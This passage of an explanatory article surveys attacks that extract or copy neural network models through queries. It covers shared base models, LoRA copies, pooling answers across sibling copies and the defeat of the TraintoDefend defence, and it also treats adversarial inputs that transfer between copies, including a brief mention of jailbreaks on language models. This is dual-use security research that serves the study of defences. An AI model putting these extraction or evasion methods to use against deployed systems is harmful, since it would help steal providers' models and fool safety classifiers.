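Providers can add noise to the scores, but this protects the table better than it protects h. In Khilar's small test model, the attack found the correct h of 64 even when the noise was as large as the scores. The error in the recovered table grew in proportion to the noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the scores to hide h, which the attack has to find first.

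Khilar also argues that the attack stops at the last layer for lack of information. In one test, the model's signals had 64 dimensions but varied in only 8 independent directions. An attacker could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the first table of the layer below without changing any output.

This barrier is weaker than it sounds, because a thief who wants a working model doesn't need the weights that never affect the output, and a commercial model's inputs exercise far more of the network than the test inputs did. Khilar leaves realistic architectures as an open problem.

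### What a sibling or a base model adds

Exact extraction gets all its information from the target's answers. If A and B had separate random starts, B's units switch on and off at different inputs from A's, and the attacker still has to find those inputs. The attacker can learn the architecture and the typical size of the weights from A, but the training recipe also gives these. If B were just A with its units reordered, a few queries would show that the two gave identical answers, and the attacker could use A. Networks trained from separate starts usually give different answers, and no published method appears to use the weights of one to recover the other's with fewer queries.

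A shared base model can reduce the number greatly. The clearest case is a classifier in which the developer keeps a public language model frozen and trains only a final layer on top. Let g(x) be the list of h numbers that the public part produces for input x. The scores are then

s = Vg(x) + c,

where only V and c are private. The attacker can calculate g(x) without querying the service, so each answer gives one linear equation per class, and h + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for everything. If h is 768, that is 769 queries, however large the frozen part is.

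*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021) reports that a small number of ordinary-looking queries produced a highly faithful copy in this setting. When the developer had also fine-tuned the public part, solving the equations was no longer enough, but combining algebra with training still worked better than training alone, without extra queries.

LoRA lies between these cases. The attacker has far fewer numbers to find than in a full model, but the updates sit inside the network, so the equations are not linear. Attackers therefore train their own update to imitate the target. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tried this on five image classifiers made by adding rank-4 updates to a public vision transformer. They generated training images from the class names and queried each target 10,000 times. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the originals and the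 copies.

| Task | Original | Copy from the same base | Copy from a different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.1 | 73.2 | 50.1 |
| General objects | 94.5 | 89.3 | 65.0 |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5 | 82.6 | 65.1 |
| Food | 91.1 | 80.6 | 44.5 |
| Flowers | 98.7 | 87.5 | 61.2 |

Starting from the same base model as the target added between 17 and 36 percentage points to the copy's accuracy. With an older extraction method, the copy of the bird classifier scored 71.0% from the same base and 6.8% from a different one. Part of the gap may reflect the quality of the other base model. The figures measure accuracy on the task, not agreement with the target, so they don't show how closely the copies reproduced the target's mistakes or weights.

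An attacker with a good base model may not need meaningful inputs. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, studied services built on BERT, a public language model, where the attacker also started from a pretrained model. The attacker could train copies only slightly worse than the originals by querying the services with random sequences of words, with some adjustments for each task. The queries cost a few hundred dollars.

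Encrypting the computation doesn't necessarily prevent such copying. Some protocols let a customer fine-tune a private adapter on their own data without seeing the adapter. *VeilTune* (2026) shows that three of these protocols reveal intermediate results that the customer can use to train a copy of the adapter. Each result depends on the adapter and on data the customer chose, so it is effectively the answer to a query.

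A related model can also help an attacker find out whether a text was in B's training data. The attacker compares B's response to the text with that of a reference model. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this works best when the reference model shares B's architecture, pretrained weights and kind of training data. The public base model was second best. The choice of reference model made little difference when the fine-tuning data were unlike the pretraining data.

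### Pooling answers from several copies

If a provider spreads queries over many separately trained copies, an attacker who doesn't know which copy gave each answer can't simply combine the answers. Exact extraction measures slopes by comparing the outputs for two nearly identical inputs. If the inputs are 0.000001 apart and the outputs come from two copies whose scores differ by 0.01, the estimated slope is wrong by 10,000. The copies also have bends in different places.

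Copies that differ only by a symmetry give identical answers, so an attacker can pool answers from all of them. Reordering or rotating a model's weights therefore doesn't protect it against attacks through queries, whether or not it helps against theft of the weights.

Jagielski and colleagues note that answering each query with a randomly chosen set of weights would break their exact extraction attack, but they did not try to adapt it. Random switching has less effect on an attack that trains a copy on the answers. The copy would learn a blend of the target models, and it might be about as accurate as any one of them but match each one's answers less closely.

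Experiments in 2023 tested attacks that use queries to copy a model from a serving system that chooses among several models for each query, based on the speed and accuracy the customer requests. The attacker first worked out which requests reliably reached the same model. The resulting copy came within 1% of the accuracy and fidelity possible when attacking a single known model. Accounting for the switching between models improved accuracy by up to 14.6% and fidelity by up to 7.7%. Adding noise to the customers' requirements reduced the attack's accuracy by up to 9.8% and its fidelity by up to 4.8%, but also made the service somewhat worse.

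That is modest protection, since the attacker still obtained most of what they wanted. It may also overstate the benefit of using siblings. The models in such a collection differ in speed and accuracy, so mixing their answers probably hinders the attack more than mixing those of equally good siblings would. But the attacker would find it harder to single out a sibling by asking for a particular speed or accuracy, and would have to recognise it by its answers. Work by Suzuki and colleagues on models' writing suggests this may be possible.

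How the provider assigns copies also matters. If each customer always gets their own copy, as in the car seller's fleet, they can send it as many queries as they like and never have to pool answers from different copies. Separate copies then hinder only customers who try to combine their answers. Wang and colleagues suggest deploying varied LoRA versions of a model as a defence against extraction, and consider their first experiments promising.

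### Training units to resemble each other

Another defence changes the weights within a single network. Kurian and Aysu introduced TraintoDefend in 2025 to make bends harder to interpret. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the incoming weights of selected pairs of units and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea was that similar units would switch at almost the same inputs, so the attacker would measure a mixture of their weights. Protecting the first layer should be enough, because the attack needs that layer to reach the next. Existing attacks failed on the protected networks within 48 hours.

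Wu and colleagues found that the units did not in fact switch together often enough to explain this. Suppose the attacker is at a bend of unit i and moves a distance ε in each direction along δ. In the first layer, another unit j also switches only if

|zⱼ| < ε |wⱼ · δ|,

where zⱼ is the value that enters its ReLU. Unless zⱼ is exactly zero, a smaller step avoids it. On six protected networks, Wu and colleagues made between 116,000 and 302,000 such measurements per network. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, none of them crossed two bends.

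The attack failed later, when it had to decide which measurements belonged to the same unit. Its rule rescaled two lists of weights and accepted them as a match if enough entries agreed, and ten could be enough for networks with 784 inputs. TraintoDefend made such partial agreement common, and in the four networks checked, the rule put every first-layer unit into one group.

Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that finds the single scaling factor that best fits all the entries, then checks how much difference remains and whether the biases agree. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, −4) agree in three of their four entries, but even the best scaling factor leaves a difference almost as large as the list itself, so the new rule rejects the match.

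With this change, recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with a relative error of at most about 0.0000002. Wu and colleagues did not report extracting the remaining layers, but their result removes the obstacle that TraintoDefend was supposed to create. It also shows that the failure of an unmodified attack is weak evidence that a defense works. Similarly, rounding the outputs stopped the original attack by hiding tiny differences in score, until other researchers measured slopes over longer distances.

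### Inputs that fool more than one copy

Many attackers need only an input that B gets wrong, not B's weights. Exact extraction is very effective for finding such inputs. Every image that Jagielski and colleagues altered to fool their extracted networks also fooled the original. A sibling predicts B's mistakes less accurately than an extracted copy does, but an attacker who has a sibling may not need to query B to prepare the attack.

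In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured how much retraining helps. They studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the same weights that Gmail used. Working with Google, they tested Magika on 1,130 files of 113 types.

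With the exact weights, an attacker could make the network misidentify a file 90% of the time by changing ten bytes. In a second test, the attacker did not use the weights, as if Google had kept them secret, but trained a substitute on similar data with a different initialisation and data order. Changes designed to fool the substitute also fooled the target 35% of the time.

Retraining prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but a third of attempts still worked. The success rate rose noticeably when the attacker added even one substitute with a different seed, and with enough substitutes it approached the rate for the exact weights. Giving the target a different architecture lowered the rate further, but using substitutes with a range of architectures recovered some of the loss.

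Nasr and colleagues concluded that new random choices alone were not an adequate defence and developed a stronger one, which Google has since deployed in Gmail. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed against the stronger defence 20% of the time.

For the car seller, this suggests that an altered road sign designed on one car's classifier would fool some of the separately trained classifiers in other cars, though the rate for road signs could be quite different. A thief who had copied the networks from several cars would be in a stronger position, because each could serve as a substitute that the thief would not have to train.

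Sharing only part of B's random choices seems to help an attacker very little. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of their clothing classifier and measured how often they agreed with the original on images altered to fool it. Agreement was 73.6% when the copies shared both the original's initialisation and its data order, 65.3% with only the same initialisation, 65.4% with only the same data order, and 67.1% with neither. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) likewise found that sharing only the initialisation or only the data order added no detectable correlation between language models' failures. A seller who changed only the data order might therefore get copies whose mistakes differ about as much as those of fully separate runs, even though their units would still match by position.
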